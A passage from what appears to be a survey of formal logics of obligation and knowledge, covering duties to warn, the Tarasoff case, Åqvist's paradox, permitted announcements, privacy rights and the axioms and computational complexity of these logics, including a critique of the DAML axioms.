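The expectation that Alice will do what she ought doesn't have to be certain. If she does so with probability r, telling her is worth 40r and silence is worth 40(1 − r), because after silence the patient benefits only if Alice departs from her duty and gives d′ by luck. At r = 0.9 the values are 36 and 4. At r = 0.5 both are 20, so the printed averages are what we would get if Alice did her duty half the time. Below 0.5 Bethany does better to keep quiet, because Alice would then tend to do the opposite of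 what the evidence supports.

### Ann, Rebecca and common knowledge of ethicality

Pacuit and colleagues had encountered this difficulty twenty years earlier. They wanted to derive both Uma's duty to treat Sam and Ann's duty to tell Uma that he is ill. Once Sam has fallen ill, the best histories are those where Uma treats him, and in all of those Ann has told her about his illness. So Ann knows that telling Uma is good.

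Their protocol does not support the second step, because it allows Uma to offer treatment at any time, whether or not Ann has spoken. In one possible history, vr, Sam vomits and Uma treats him unprompted. If nothing else happens, this history has a value of 1, as high as any in which Ann speaks first. Some of the best continuations after v therefore don't contain Ann's message, so G(m) is false and Ann has no duty to send it.

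Their later discussion contains the missing premise. They assume

K_Ann(K_Uma sick ↔ ○treat),

where ○ means "at the next tick". Ann knows that Uma will treat Sam if and only if Uma knows he is ill. Both directions matter. From left to right, the premise ensures that telling Uma leads to treatment. From right to left, it rules out treatment by a doctor who has heard nothing, and so removes vr. Once we delete every history that breaks the premise, all the histories in which Sam gets treatment contain Ann's message. She then has a duty to send it.

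So both logics need an assumption about what the informed person will do. Without it, Ann has no duty to tell in the history-based logic, while in DAML Bethany has both a duty to tell and a duty to keep silent.

Pacuit and colleagues trace the premise to common knowledge of ethicality, their assumption that all the agents act on the shared values and that this is common knowledge. They model it on game theorists' assumption of common knowledge of rationality.

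One level of knowledge may not be enough. Suppose Sam can reach Uma only through Ann. Telling Ann helps him only if she then tells Uma, and Ann has a reason to do that only if she expects Uma to treat him. Sam must therefore know that Ann knows that Uma would treat him. Each additional messenger adds another level, and common knowledge covers chains of any length.

As with Alice and Bethany, the safe procedure is to work out Uma's duty with all her options open, then remove the histories in which she breaks it, and only then work out Ann's duty. Pacuit and colleagues describe their protocol as already leaving out the histories in which Uma knows that Sam is ill but fails to treat him. If we left those out from the start, Uma would treat Sam in every continuation of vm, so treating him would count as good whatever values we assigned, even if the treatment were poison. But their argument about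 Uma compares treating with not treating, so it needs those histories. They mention starting from a larger protocol and cutting it down as a more ambitious analysis.

They also assume that Uma knows a message has come if and only if Sam is ill. This is too strong, because Uma always knows whether she has received a message, so she would always know whether Sam was ill. If no message came, she could infer that he was well. The original case, in which he is ill and she has no idea, would be impossible. Uma needs to know only that Ann doesn't raise false alarms. Still, ethicality gives some support to the stronger assumption. If Uma knows that Ann would report an illness at the very next tick, then she can infer from each quiet tick that Sam had not fallen ill before the last one.

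Ann's duty is also in doubt because someone else may already have told Uma without Ann's knowledge. Pacuit and colleagues reply that Ann still has a default duty, which is right if such histories are less plausible than the rest. But if Sam is just as likely to phone Uma himself, some of the best continuations contain his call in place of Ann's message. Then neither Ann nor Sam has even a default duty to contact Uma, as with the neighbours in the Genovese case.

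Working backwards with probabilities gives a more reasonable answer. In the hospital example, let s be the probability that Alice has already heard about the allergy, and assume again that she does what she ought. Telling her is worth 40, and silence is worth 40s. Bethany ought to tell Alice unless Bethany is certain that someone else has, or telling her has drawbacks that outweigh the gain of 40(1 − s).

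A second difference arises when Ann doubts that Uma, the doctor, would act on the news. According to Pacuit and colleagues, Ann clearly has no obligation to tell Uma if she justifiably believes that Uma would not treat Ann's father, Sam, even if she knew he was sick. Suppose instead that Ann thinks there is a 10% chance that Uma would treat Sam if told and no chance that she would otherwise. With their values of 1 for treating a sick man and 0 for leaving him untreated, telling Uma has an expected value of 0.1 and silence has 0. Under an averaging rule, Ann should therefore tell her. This seems the better verdict, since telling Uma requires only a short walk.

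Rebecca's case is the model for Bethany's. Rebecca knows of Uma's mistaken default duty, K_Rebecca B_Uma G(d), and Pacuit and colleagues infer from this that she ought to tell Uma about the allergy. They don't spell out the intermediate step, which again requires ethicality. Uma will do her default duty, so she will inject d unless Rebecca speaks. The patient therefore gets the right drug in exactly the histories in which Rebecca speaks. The warning is necessary because Uma is conscientious. If she picked drugs at random, the patient might get d′ without Rebecca's help, and telling Uma would no longer count as good.

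### Blame for a missing warning

A court can also ask, after the event, who should have spoken. *Duty to Warn in Strategic Games* (Naumov and Tao, 2019) presents a logic based on a well-known legal case. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, killed Tatiana Tarasoff. He had told Lawrence Moore, his therapist at the university's clinic, that he intended to murder her, and Moore had informed the campus police. Her parents sued the university. In 1976 the California Supreme Court ruled that a therapist in such a position must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim, which may include warning her or people likely to alert her.

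Their formula B_C^D φ means that φ happened, and that group C knew how group D could have prevented it. More exactly, it is true if two conditions hold:

- φ is true in what actually happened.
- There is one combined action for D that prevents φ in every course of events that starts from a situation C can't tell apart from the actual one.

The model of the case has two possible starting points, one where Poddar's depression peaks in October and one where it peaks in November. He can attack or not, and the parents can take Tatiana on holiday in either month. A holiday in the month when his depression peaks saves her. That month is actually October, which the university knows but the parents don't.

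With the peak in October, a holiday that month would have prevented her death whatever Poddar did. The university knew this, so B_university^parents(killed) is true. The parents did not know which month the peak would come in, and a holiday in one month would fail if the peak came in the other, so B_parents^parents(killed) is false and they are not to blame. Poddar is to blame because he knew he could prevent her death by not attacking her.

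The formula describes blame after the event, but one of Naumov and Tao's axioms is that if C is to blame for φ, then C knew beforehand that it would be to blame if φ happened. The university could therefore have worked out before the attack that both it and Poddar would be responsible for Tatiana's death.

This approach doesn't assume that the parents would have heeded a warning, only that they had an effective action available. However, that action must be guaranteed to work. Suppose Bethany stays silent, Alice gives d, and the patient doesn't recover. Drug d′ fails in 60% of cases, so Alice had no action that was sure to prevent this outcome, and on this approach Bethany isn't to blame for it. Under an averaging rule, Bethany is at fault for the same silence, because telling was worth 40 and silence 0.

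The definition also contains no values, so it doesn't account for what is lost by preventing φ. Let φ be "an allergic patient gets d". Alice knew she could have prevented this by always giving d′, so she herself is to blame under the formula, even though giving d had the higher average value on the information she had. φ also doesn't have to be bad. If Sam could not have recovered without treatment, and Rebecca knew this, then after his recovery she counts as having known how Uma could have prevented it, but that doesn't mean Rebecca should have warned Uma.

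Groups raise a further difficulty because Naumov and Tao credit a group with everything its members could work out by pooling their information. Suppose the danger could peak in October, November or December, and it actually peaks in October. One therapist can rule out only November and another only December. Neither knows which month the parents should choose, but together they could have worked it out, so under the formula they are to blame as a pair, even if they never met. Every larger group that contains them is also to blame. Naumov and Tao consider restricting blame to the smallest group with the necessary knowledge, but they leave this out of the basic definition because there are several ways to formulate the restriction, each of which their language can already express.

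## Duties to know, and permission to tell or keep silent

Bethany had a duty to do something that would result in Alice's knowing. Other duties are duties to know something. A security guard ought to know when there is a robbery at his bank, and a hospital ought to know how its patients are. In 1967 Lennart Åqvist showed that such duties are surprisingly hard to express in logic.

### The guard and the robbery

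Let r stand for "there is a robbery at the bank", and suppose it is true. Jones, the guard, ought to know about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Paradox of Epistemic Obligation (Åqvist 1967)* derives the trouble in standard deontic logic:

1. O K_Jones r: Jones ought to know that there is a robbery.
2. K_Jones r → r: knowledge implies truth.
3. O r: there ought to be a robbery. This follows from 1 and 2, because in this logic whatever follows from something obligatory is also obligatory.

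If Jones knows of a robbery in every ideal world, then every ideal world contains a robbery, so there ought to be a robbery (O r). But there ought *not* to be one (O¬r), and O r and O¬r can't both be true, so an ordinary situation comes out as contradictory.

The paradox also arises in DKCDL when the condition is empty. If ⊙_i(K_Jones r|⊤) is true, then in all the best worlds of i's information cell, Jones knows of a robbery. So r is true in those worlds, and ⊙_i(r|⊤) follows.

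Conditioning on the robbery blocks this. For example, suppose the bank's manager doesn't know whether there is a robbery, and there are two norms, the stronger first: ¬r, and ¬r ∨ K_Jones r ("there is no robbery, or Jones knows of it"). Three worlds are enough for this example, and Jones can't tell world a from world c.

| World | Robbery? | Does Jones know of one? | Norms met |
|---|---|---|---|
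| a | no | no | 2 |
| b | yes | yes | 1 |
| c | yes | no | 0 |

The manager considers all three worlds possible. World a is the best, so ⊙_manager(¬r|⊤) is true. World b is the best world with a robbery, so ⊙_manager(K_Jones r|r) is also true. Only the trivial ⊙_manager(r|r) follows about the robbery.

But the solution works only while the manager doesn't know about the robbery. If a customer phones to tell her, ⊙_manager(K_Jones r|⊤) becomes true, and so does ⊙_manager(r|⊤), because anything she knows counts as obligatory in DKCDL.

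Jones's own information gives an even worse result. At c, he considers a and c possible. Only c has a robbery, and he doesn't know of it there, so ⊙_Jones(¬K_Jones r|r) is true, which means that given a robbery, he ought *not* to know about it. To get a sensible duty for Jones, we have to evaluate it from someone else's point of view.

### Three other solutions and their costs

Li, in *The Logic of Epistemic Obligation and Two-dimensional Semantics*, adds a second test for any solution. Nobody can know something false, so if "ought" implies "can", nobody ought to know something false either. The principle O K_i φ → φ should therefore be valid. Unfortunately, it clashes with positive introspection, the law that people know what they know:

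1. O K_i K_i φ → K_i φ. This is the principle applied to K_i φ.
2. K_i K_i φ ↔ K_i φ, by positive introspection and the fact that knowledge implies truth.
3. O K_i K_i φ ↔ O K_i φ, because we can replace a formula inside O with an equivalent one.
4. O K_i φ → K_i φ, from 1 and 3.

Line 4 means that people already know everything they ought to know. A guard could then never fail in a duty to know, so such a duty would be pointless.

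A popular way to avoid Åqvist's paradox, due to Hulstijn (2008), is to say that Jones ought to know *whether* there is a robbery, O(K_Jones r ∨ K_Jones ¬r). This doesn't imply that there ought to be one. However, it fails Li's test if we add that there ought not to be a robbery. Then there is no robbery in any ideal world, and Jones knows whether there is one, so he knows that there isn't. So he ought to know that there is no robbery, even while one is happening.

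Another option is to restrict what O can apply to. Aucher, Boella and van der Torre (2010), in *Privacy policies with modal logic*, use one operator for a person's actual knowledge and another for the knowledge the person would ideally have. O applies only to formulas about ideal knowledge, so the language can express neither "there ought to be a robbery" nor "there ought not to be a robbery". Ideal knowledge also implies truth in their models, so if Jones ought to know of a robbery, every ideal world still contains one, although no formula in the language expresses this.

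Li's own solution develops an idea of Risto Hilpinen's. It analyses knowledge as true belief and keeps the truth part outside the duty. Li evaluates each formula at a pair of worlds, the actual world and the one under consideration. O moves the second to the ideal worlds and leaves the actual world fixed. "Jones ought to know that there is a robbery" then means that there actually is a robbery and that, in every ideal world, Jones believes there is one. The ideal worlds themselves may contain no robberies. Li's principle holds, but line 4 above doesn't follow, because Jones may not actually believe what he believes in the ideal worlds.

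The drawback is that the ideal worlds are odd. In Li's example, the one ideal world contains no robbery, but Jones believes that there is one. Whenever there ought to be no robbery and Jones ought to know of the robbery, both in Li's sense, it follows that Jones ought to believe there is a robbery, so he has a false belief in every ideal world. We also lose line 3, because although "Jones knows it" and "Jones knows that he knows it" remain equivalent as plain statements (given introspective beliefs), we can no longer swap them inside O.

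Of these solutions, the conditional duty seems the least costly, since what Jones ought to know does depend on what has happened.

### A hospital that should have known

In Pacuit and colleagues' third example, a hospital patient is having a heart attack. Unlike Uma, the hospital can't excuse itself by saying that nobody told it, because it has a duty to know its patients' condition. Pacuit and colleagues conclude that a duty that depends on knowledge and a duty to have that knowledge together amount to a duty without qualification.

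This conclusion follows from Hansson's conditional but not from their definitions. Let m stand for "the patient is having a heart attack" and t for "the hospital treats her". Suppose the hospital ought to know of an attack, given that there is one, ○(K_h m|m), and ought to treat her, given that there is an attack and it knows of it, ○(t|m ∧ K_h m).

1. By the first premise, the hospital knows of the attack in all the best worlds where there is one.
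2. Those worlds are therefore also the best of the worlds where there is an attack and the hospital knows of it.
3. By the second premise, it treats her in all of them, so ○(t|m) is true.

The condition no longer mentions knowledge. This doesn't happen in Uma's case if the only norm is "if Uma knows that Sam is ill, she treats him". A world where Sam is ill and Uma doesn't know it satisfies that norm even if she doesn't treat him, so it doesn't follow that she ought to treat him given only that he is ill.

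A court can use the conclusion to judge the hospital, but the staff can't use it during the attack, since they don't know that its condition is true. A duty that guides them has to apply earlier and require them to check on the patient. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of an attack tonight is 1%, that an unnoticed attack has a value of −1,000, and that monitoring has a value of −1 and always allows treatment in time. Monitoring then has an expected value of −1, and not monitoring has −10. The hospital therefore ought to monitor her, and it can know this in advance. If it doesn't monitor her, its later ignorance results from a broken duty and is a poor excuse. On this account, though, Uma escapes a similar duty only because calling on all her neighbours every night would be too great a burden, and not because she has no special responsibility for them.

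### Announcements that reveal too much

Some duties require that a person *not* know something, so anyone who has the information has to work out which true statements they may make.

In a logic that Balbiani and Seban published in 2011, the modeller specifies which announcements are permitted. A relation lists the sets of worlds that an announcement may leave, and a speaker may announce φ if φ is true throughout at least one listed set. Li, Gabbay and Markovich (2022), in *Dynamic Deontic Logic for Permitted Announcements*, object that such a list separates permitted from forbidden announcements without explaining the difference. The logic also implies that anyone who may announce "p and q" may announce p alone. In many countries, however, a pharmacist may advertise a medicine only if the advertisement mentions its side effects.

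Li and colleagues instead derive the permission to make an announcement from the announcement's results. A speaker may announce φ if φ is true and there is no violation afterwards. There is a violation if some formula about facts or knowledge is true after the announcement but was false in every ideal world of the original model. In their example, a company lets its branches publish employees' names but doesn't want the public to know their email addresses. Anyone who knows how the company forms the addresses can work them out from the names. Publishing the names would therefore give them forbidden knowledge, so the branches may not publish the names, although the names are not secret.

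The language omits an obligation operator, partly because one would allow it to express Åqvist's paradox. But the paradox returns in another form. Suppose there is a robbery (r), and no ideal world contains one. Then r is true now and false in every ideal world, so there is already a violation, and no announcement can end it. Nobody may then announce anything, even to tell Jones about the robbery. A footnote considers counting only formulas that mention knowledge, but that doesn't help, because "There is a robbery, and Jones either knows it or doesn't" mentions knowledge and is true in exactly the same worlds as r.

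Li, Aucher and colleagues (2025), in *From Knowledge to Action*, avoid this problem by sorting the listener's states of knowledge, and not the worlds, into ideal and non-ideal ones. A state of knowledge is a set of worlds the listener might consider possible, and it always includes the actual world. Let X be the listener's present state, and let X_φ be the part of X where φ is true, which is what remains after someone announces φ. Then:

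- φ is *strongly permitted* if X_φ is ideal. The speaker may announce φ and leave it at that.
- φ is *weakly permitted* if some ideal state lies inside X_φ. The speaker may announce φ as part of a longer message.
- φ is *obligatory* if it is true and every ideal state inside X also lies inside X_φ. No acceptable state is within reach unless the listener learns φ.

For Jones, the ideal states are those that contain only worlds with a robbery. Telling him about the robbery is then strongly permitted and obligatory, and nothing follows about whether there ought to be a robbery. However, the language can't express that there ought not to be one, or that Jones has a duty to know about it.

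### Two harmless facts and a secret

The best-known test case comes from Aucher and colleagues. A server keeps a private log of who visited which websites, but a list of visits with numbers in place of names is useful for configuring a firewall. In the 2025 version, s stands for the contents of that list, h for the key that matches numbers to users, and v for the private information about who visited what. Bob knows that s and h together imply v, so he considers seven worlds possible, one for each combination of truth values except the one where s and h are true and v is false. In the actual world, s, h and v are all true. The policy forbids only states in which Bob knows v. The verdicts below follow from the definition of strong permission.

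| Announcement | What is true in the worlds left | Does Bob know v? | Strongly permitted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| s | s only; s and v; all three | no | yes |
| h | h only; h and v; all three | no | yes |
| s and h | all three | yes | no |

The server may announce either fact but not both, so once it has announced s, it may no longer announce h, even as part of a longer message. Whether an announcement is permitted therefore depends on both the policy and what the listener already knows.

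Earlier announcements can also create a duty to speak. Suppose a listener may know p only if he also knows c, that p is classified. At the start, the speaker may announce "p and c" but not p alone. She may also announce c first and then p, since the listener's state is acceptable after each step. If she announces p first, the listener knows p without knowing c, which is the only forbidden state. She then has a duty to announce c and may no longer stay silent.

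A choice between two messages is harder to express. To buy a plane ticket, Alice has to give the airline her name and either her phone number or her email address. Giving her name is obligatory. Giving her name and phone number is strongly permitted, and so is giving her name and email address. But announcing the disjunction "my number is this or my address is that" isn't enough, because the airline would then know neither. Li and colleagues' logic would need an operator for choosing between announcements.

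The 2025 logic also handles leaks badly. If Bob already knows v, no further announcement can make him forget it, so no ideal state can be reached. By the definitions, every true statement is then obligatory and none is permitted. We want a second-best duty instead, such as warning Bob that the information is confidential. We can't derive one from a plain division into ideal and non-ideal states, for the same reason that we couldn't use standard deontic logic to work out what to do once Sam was ill.

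### Policies about knowledge

A policy can restrict what agents may know instead of listing forbidden messages. In *A Dynamic Logic for Privacy Compliance*, Aucher, Boella and van der Torre (2011) argue that such lists are easy to enforce but hard to write. If messages s and h together reveal v, a list that forbids sending h after s must also forbid sending s after h, and it still fails if someone finds another way to reveal v. The rule "Bob may not know v" covers every way, including ones nobody has thought of yet, but the system then has to work out what each message would reveal.

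Permission to know something also differs from permission to send it. In an example from Aucher and colleagues' 2010 paper, you are allowed to know what is in your medical file, but someone who isn't a doctor may not be allowed to send it to you. The paper therefore specifies the sender in each permission, writing P_s K_r φ to mean that sender s may let recipient r know φ.

In the 2011 paper, a message is permitted if sending it doesn't break the policy. A permitted message is obligatory if the recipient doesn't already know its content and ought to know it. Unlike the 2025 logic, the 2011 logic allows for duties after a leak. For example, if the sender has disclosed a secret address, a further rule can require her to tell the recipient that the address is classified.

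Policies can themselves be secret. If someone asks whether a person is a secret agent, the reply "I can't tell you" reveals that the person is one, because the reply would have been "no" if they were not. Aucher and colleagues keep such a policy secret with a second rule, ¬P_s K_r ¬P_s K_r p, which means that the sender may not let the recipient know that the sender may not let the recipient know p.

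All this assumes that the recipient has only one source of information. *Permissible Knowledge Pooling* (Dong 2024) splits the website case between two servers. One knows which number each user has, and the other knows which sites each number visited. A customer may buy access to either server but not to both. In Dong's model, certain links between worlds count as acceptable, and a server may share its knowledge if the customer still has at least one acceptable link from the actual world afterwards. The customer starts with two such links, each to a world where the connection between users and sites fails. Each server's knowledge removes a different one, so either server may share what it knows, but after one has shared, the other may not.

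In the example, the acceptable link must be one that the customer still has. Dong also gives a looser definition, which requires only that an acceptable link start from some world the customer considers possible. Under this definition, sharing would never become forbidden, because the acceptable links stay fixed and she always considers the actual world possible.

Dong defines "ought to know" in terms of permission to know, which, as Dong notes, avoids Åqvist's paradox. But the definition gives agents far too many duties, because it implies that anyone who doesn't know that φ is false ought to know φ. If Jones has no idea whether there is a robbery, the definition implies both that he ought to know that there is one and that he ought to know that there isn't.

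### Rights to privacy

A policy specifies what the server must do, but not whom the server wrongs by breaking it. In *Understanding Privacy By Formalizing It*, Markovich, Pedersen and Slavkovik (2026) therefore treat privacy as a bundle of rights. They build on the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld, who held that one person's claim is another person's duty. The formula O_{c→a} φ means that c owes it to a that φ, and it is true if φ holds in every world that is ideal with respect to c's duties to a. E_c φ means that c sees to it that φ, and ◇K_b φ means that b has access to the information φ.

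With these operators they can separate several things that people call a right to privacy:

- **A claim against the state.** O_{s→a} E_s O_{c→a} E_c ◇E_a ¬◇K_b φ: the state owes it to Alice (a) to place a company (c) under a duty to her, namely to make it possible for her to deny b access.
- **A freedom.** ¬O_{a→b} E_a K_b φ: Alice doesn't owe it to b to tell him.
- **An immunity.** ¬◇E_b O_{a→b} E_a ◇K_b φ: b can't place her under a duty to give him access.

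Sometimes Alice can't stop b from learning the information, for instance because he is a carer she depends on. Her right may then be the power to forbid him to pass it on, or even to mention it to her.

The formulas specify exactly who owes what to whom, but the logic does little to determine which acts would break these duties, because it has no axioms linking action to knowledge. In the example of the company that publishes names, the public comes to know the addresses if it knows how to turn names into addresses. But the logic can't derive that the company *saw to it* that the public knows the addresses, so a duty not to see to this would not forbid publishing the names. The logics of announcements handle this step from the act to the resulting knowledge.

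Markovich and colleagues also include a right to transparency, under which the company owes it to Alice to let her know whether anyone has access to her data. They use "know whether" to avoid Åqvist's paradox, but the problem we saw with Jones reappears. Suppose the company also owes it to Alice to keep b out. Then in every ideal world b has no access and Alice knows this, so the company owes it to her to see to it that she knows b has no access. If b has in fact gained access, the company has a duty to make her know something false. A duty to report the breach would have to be conditional on the breach, as Jones's duty was on the robbery.

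## Axioms, proofs and the cost of computation

Dynamic epistemic logic, unlike the logic of privacy rights, has axioms that link an event to the knowledge that results from it. These axioms let us work out what holds after an event without building the updated model. The usual proof that an axiom system is complete, meaning that it proves every valid formula (one true at all worlds of all models), also uses them.

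### Pushing the event inward

There is one axiom for each kind of formula that can follow an event operator:

- [U,e]p ↔ (pre(e) → p), if p is a basic proposition
- [U,e]¬φ ↔ (pre(e) → ¬[U,e]φ)
- [U,e](φ ∧ ψ) ↔ ([U,e]φ ∧ [U,e]ψ)
- [U,e]K_iφ ↔ (pre(e) → K_i[U,f]φ for every event f that i considers possible when e occurs)

If events can change facts, post(e)(p) replaces the second p in the first axiom. On the right side of each axiom, the operator either applies to a shorter formula than on the left or does not appear.

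In the version of the private message example considered here, Rebecca can't tell Ann's report e (precondition q, "Sam is ill") from the event f, in which nothing happens. To determine whether Rebecca will know after the report that Sam is ill, we check whether the formula [U,e]K_Rebecca q is true.

1. By the last axiom, it is equivalent to q → (K_Rebecca[U,e]q ∧ K_Rebecca[U,f]q).
2. By the first axiom, [U,e]q is equivalent to q → q, which is always true, and [U,f]q is equivalent to ⊤ → q, which is just q.
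3. What remains is q → K_Rebecca q.

So if Sam is ill, Rebecca will know it after the message only if she already knows it. She doesn't, so the formula is false at the actual world, which matches the result of the product update.

The completeness proof applies this procedure to an arbitrary valid formula. We remove the event operators one at a time, starting with the innermost, until we have a formula of ordinary epistemic logic. This formula is also valid, because each step replaces a formula with an equivalent one. S5 is complete, so we can prove this formula in S5 and then use the reduction axioms to derive the original.

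### The extra step in DKCDL

Grossi and colleagues also have to remove the obligation operator. They do it with one more axiom:

⊙_i(φ|ψ) ↔ K_i(λ → φ)

Here λ is a formula true at exactly the best ψ-worlds in i's information cell. The axiom follows an old proposal by Anderson and Stig Kanger to define "it ought to be that φ" as "necessarily, if all obligations are met, then φ".

λ is a disjunction with one part for each norm on the list and one for ⊤, which serves as a weakest norm that every world meets. The part for a norm χ is true at a world if three things hold:

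- χ is true there.
- ψ is true there.
- Agent i knows that ψ is false wherever a norm stronger than χ is true.

In the doctor's case the norms were ¬q and ¬q ∨ p, where p stands for "Sam gets treatment". For an unconditional obligation ψ is ⊤, and the three parts of λ simplify to:

- ¬q, from the first norm
- (¬q ∨ p) ∧ K_Uma q, from the second
- K_Uma(q ∧ ¬p), from ⊤

Before Ann shouts, Uma doesn't know that Sam is ill, so only the first part can be true, and λ is true in exactly the worlds where he is well. He goes untreated in one of those worlds, so K_Uma(λ → p) is false and Uma has no duty to treat him. After the shout, he is ill in every world of her cell, so she knows he is ill. λ is then equivalent to p, so K_Uma(λ → p) is trivially true and she has a duty to treat him.

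We can also start from the formula [U,e]⊙_Uma(p|⊤), "after Ann's shout, Uma ought to treat Sam", and eliminate both operators. We replace the obligation first and then push the event inward. After simplification this leaves

q → ¬K_Uma(q → ¬p).

This means that if Sam is ill, Uma considers it possible that he is ill and gets treatment. The duty is now a plain statement about what she knows before the shout.

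Since λ is built from the norms, the axiom differs for each list of norms, and Grossi and colleagues prove completeness for a family of systems, one per list. Their proof also requires the norms to form a single chain from strongest to weakest. Suppose there are two unordered norms, "the promise is kept" and "the injured get help", and the agent considers two worlds possible. In one she only keeps the promise, and in the other she does both. The second world is better, so she ought to help the injured. But because the norms are unordered, λ is true at both worlds, and K_i(λ → "the injured get help") is false. The axiom therefore fails, even though the ranking compares every pair of worlds in the model.

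### DAML's axioms against its own definitions

Cignarale aims for the same kind of proof. His language has an extra kind of atom, the expectation atom, which is true if no other action on the agent's menu has a higher average than α. Let us write it top(α), and shorten O_i(U,α|φ) to O(α|φ). His new axioms are:

- **E1:** the disjunction of the expectation atoms top_i(α_i), taken over all agents i
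- **E2:** top(α) → K_i top(α)
- **R1:** O(α|p) ↔ (pre(α) ∧ p ∧ top(α))
- **R2:** O(α|φ ∧ ψ) ↔ (O(α|φ) ∧ O(α|ψ))
- **R3** (in the form that the soundness proof uses): O(α|¬φ) ↔ (pre(α) ∧ ¬O(α|φ))
- **R4:** O(α|K_iφ) ↔ K_iO(α|φ)
- **R5:** O(α|⟨U′,β⟩φ) ↔ (⟨U ∘ U′, α;β⟩φ ∧ top(α))
- **R6:** O(α|O_i(U′,β|φ)) ↔ (O_i(U ∘ U′, α;β|φ) ∧ top(α))

His truth definition makes O(α|φ) equivalent to ⟨U,α⟩φ ∧ top(α). If we again compute top(α) from the averages over the agent's cell, only E2, R1, R2 and R5 are correct.

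Some of the faults look like slips. One rule lets us infer ⟨U,α⟩φ from φ. Since ⊤ is provable, so is ⟨U,α⟩⊤, which is equivalent to pre(α). Every action's precondition is then a theorem. If Ann's menu contains "say truthfully that Sam is ill" and "say truthfully that Sam is well", we can prove that Sam is both ill and well. The system as printed is therefore inconsistent, and it is trivially complete because every formula is provable. The rule's conclusion should be [U,α]φ.

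The disjunction in E1 should range over the actions on one menu. Cignarale explains E1 as "at least one expectation atom holds for each agent", but if the rescuer at the mine is the only agent, the disjunction as printed has only one member, so we can derive that blocking shaft A scores highest.

R3 lacks top(α) on the right, and this has odd results:

1. By R2 and R3, O(α|p ∧ ¬p) is equivalent to O(α|p) ∧ pre(α) ∧ ¬O(α|p), so it is never true.
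2. ⊤ is the negation of p ∧ ¬p, so by R3, O(α|⊤) is equivalent to pre(α).

The rescuer then ought to do whatever she can do, and the averages play no part.

The translation that the completeness proof uses has one more slip. It turns ⟨U,α⟩K_iφ into pre(α) ∧ K_iφ, without an event operator after K_i. "Ann can shout, and Uma will then know that Sam is ill" would become "Sam is ill and Uma knows it", so nobody could learn anything from an event.

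The remaining faults are more serious. Cignarale's lemma that an agent always knows her own oughts, O(α|φ) ↔ K_iO(α|φ), conflicts with R1. Suppose the miners are in shaft A and nine survive. By R1, O(block neither|in A) is true in that world. By the lemma, the rescuer knows this, so it is true throughout her cell. By R1 again, the miners are in A throughout her cell, so she knows where they are, which contradicts the puzzle's premise that she doesn't. Of the two, only R1 follows from the truth definition.

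R4 fails because it requires the agent to know the action's precondition. If φ is "nine survive", the left side is true at the same world, because the rescuer will know φ once she has blocked neither shaft. The right side is true only if the action of blocking neither shaft can be executed at every world she now considers possible, but its precondition fails wherever ten survive or none do. Preconditions in DAML encode outcomes, so an agent will rarely know them before she acts.

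R6 fails for Professor Procrastinate. Declining is her best action today, and once she has declined, working is as good as idling, so the left side of R6 is true for "decline, then work". But the whole plan is worse than "agree, then work", so the right side is false. R6 would hold if we compared a plan only with plans that begin with the same action.

R4 and R6 also cover only one agent at a time. No axiom applies when the condition is another agent's knowledge or duty. For example, the axioms can't reduce the formula about Bethany and Alice, which was meant to show what the logic can do.

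The most serious gap is in the treatment of expectation atoms. Cignarale argues that adding a set of atoms to epistemic logic leaves its completeness intact, but these atoms can change truth value when an agent learns something. For example, top(block A) is false before the lookout's report and true after it. The first reduction axiom would rule out this change if top(block A) were treated as an ordinary basic proposition. If it isn't, no axiom covers ⟨N, report⟩top(block A), and the reduction stops there. The atoms also don't specify a menu of options. Blocking A has the top score if the only alternative is blocking B, but not if the rescuer can also leave both shafts open, so one atom can't cover both menus.

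All this applies to the May 2026 preprint, and no revised version seems to have appeared by early December. It doesn't affect the verdicts calculated earlier, which came from the averages, not the axioms.

### What a repaired system would need

The definition repaired in connection with Alice and Bethany gives a single axiom that can replace R1 to R6:

O_i(U,α|φ) ↔ (¬K_i¬pre(α) ∧ K_i[U,α]φ ∧ top_i(U,α))

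So agent i considers it possible that α can be done, she knows that φ will hold if α is done, and no other action on menu U scores higher. In S5, each of these conditions is true either throughout her cell or nowhere in it, so the lemma about knowing one's oughts becomes correct. φ is now in the scope of an ordinary event operator, so the standard axioms apply to it, regardless of whose knowledge or duty it mentions.

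The remaining problem is that a score atom records only which action wins, which isn't enough to predict which will win after some news. We could replace these atoms with a comparison, "the φ-worlds in i's cell have at least as high an average value as the χ-worlds". An action then has the top score if its precondition does at least as well in this comparison as every other precondition on the menu. To predict the comparison after a public announcement of a plain fact, we add that fact to both sides, provided the preconditions also state plain facts. For the lookout's report, we compare "in A and the rescuer blocks A" with "in A and nine survive" and get 10 against 9. Private events, as when the foreman may have whispered to his deputy, can split worlds into unequal numbers of copies, so the language would need weighted sums like those of van Benthem, Gerbrandy and Kooi.

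Even if E1 were corrected, somebody would still have to find axioms for the comparison itself and prove them complete. For instance, two actions with the same precondition always have the same average, but E1 and E2 don't imply this.

### Checking a duty after a given sequence

Reduction axioms are useful for proofs but can be a poor way to calculate. Aucher and Schwarzentruber (2013) point out in *On the Complexity of Dynamic Epistemic Logic* that the formula without events may be exponentially longer than the original. In DKCDL, rewriting ⊙ makes it longer still. With n norms, λ contains 2(n + 1) copies of the condition ψ. If there are two norms and obligations are nested ten levels deep, each in the condition of the one above, the innermost condition appears 6¹⁰ times, or about 60 million.

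It is better to evaluate the formula directly in a model, which computer scientists call model checking. This is fast for formulas about knowledge alone, since the time grows only polynomially with the size of the input. It stays polynomial when the only actions are public announcements. Aucher and Schwarzentruber proved that with action models the problem is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, possibly in exponential time.

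The algorithm saves memory by representing a world after n events as an initial world followed by a list of those events, instead of building the updated model. It checks the events' preconditions in order, then reuses the memory for the next list.

*On the Computational Complexity of Model Checking for Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (de Haan and van de Pol, 2018) examines S5 models, which are the relevant ones for most logics of obligation. If each event operator names one specific event, model checking takes polynomial time for a single agent and events that don't change the facts. With two or more agents, it is PSPACE-complete, even with only three basic propositions.

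DKCDL contains ordinary dynamic epistemic logic, so it is at least as hard, but it should be no harder. To evaluate ⊙_i(φ|ψ), we can go through the worlds in the cell one at a time and record the highest number of norms met at any ψ-world, then go through them again to check φ at those ψ-worlds that reach that number. For DAML, we would keep a running total of the values and a count of the worlds. Both procedures need only polynomial memory, but we infer this from the published algorithm, and it is not a published theorem.

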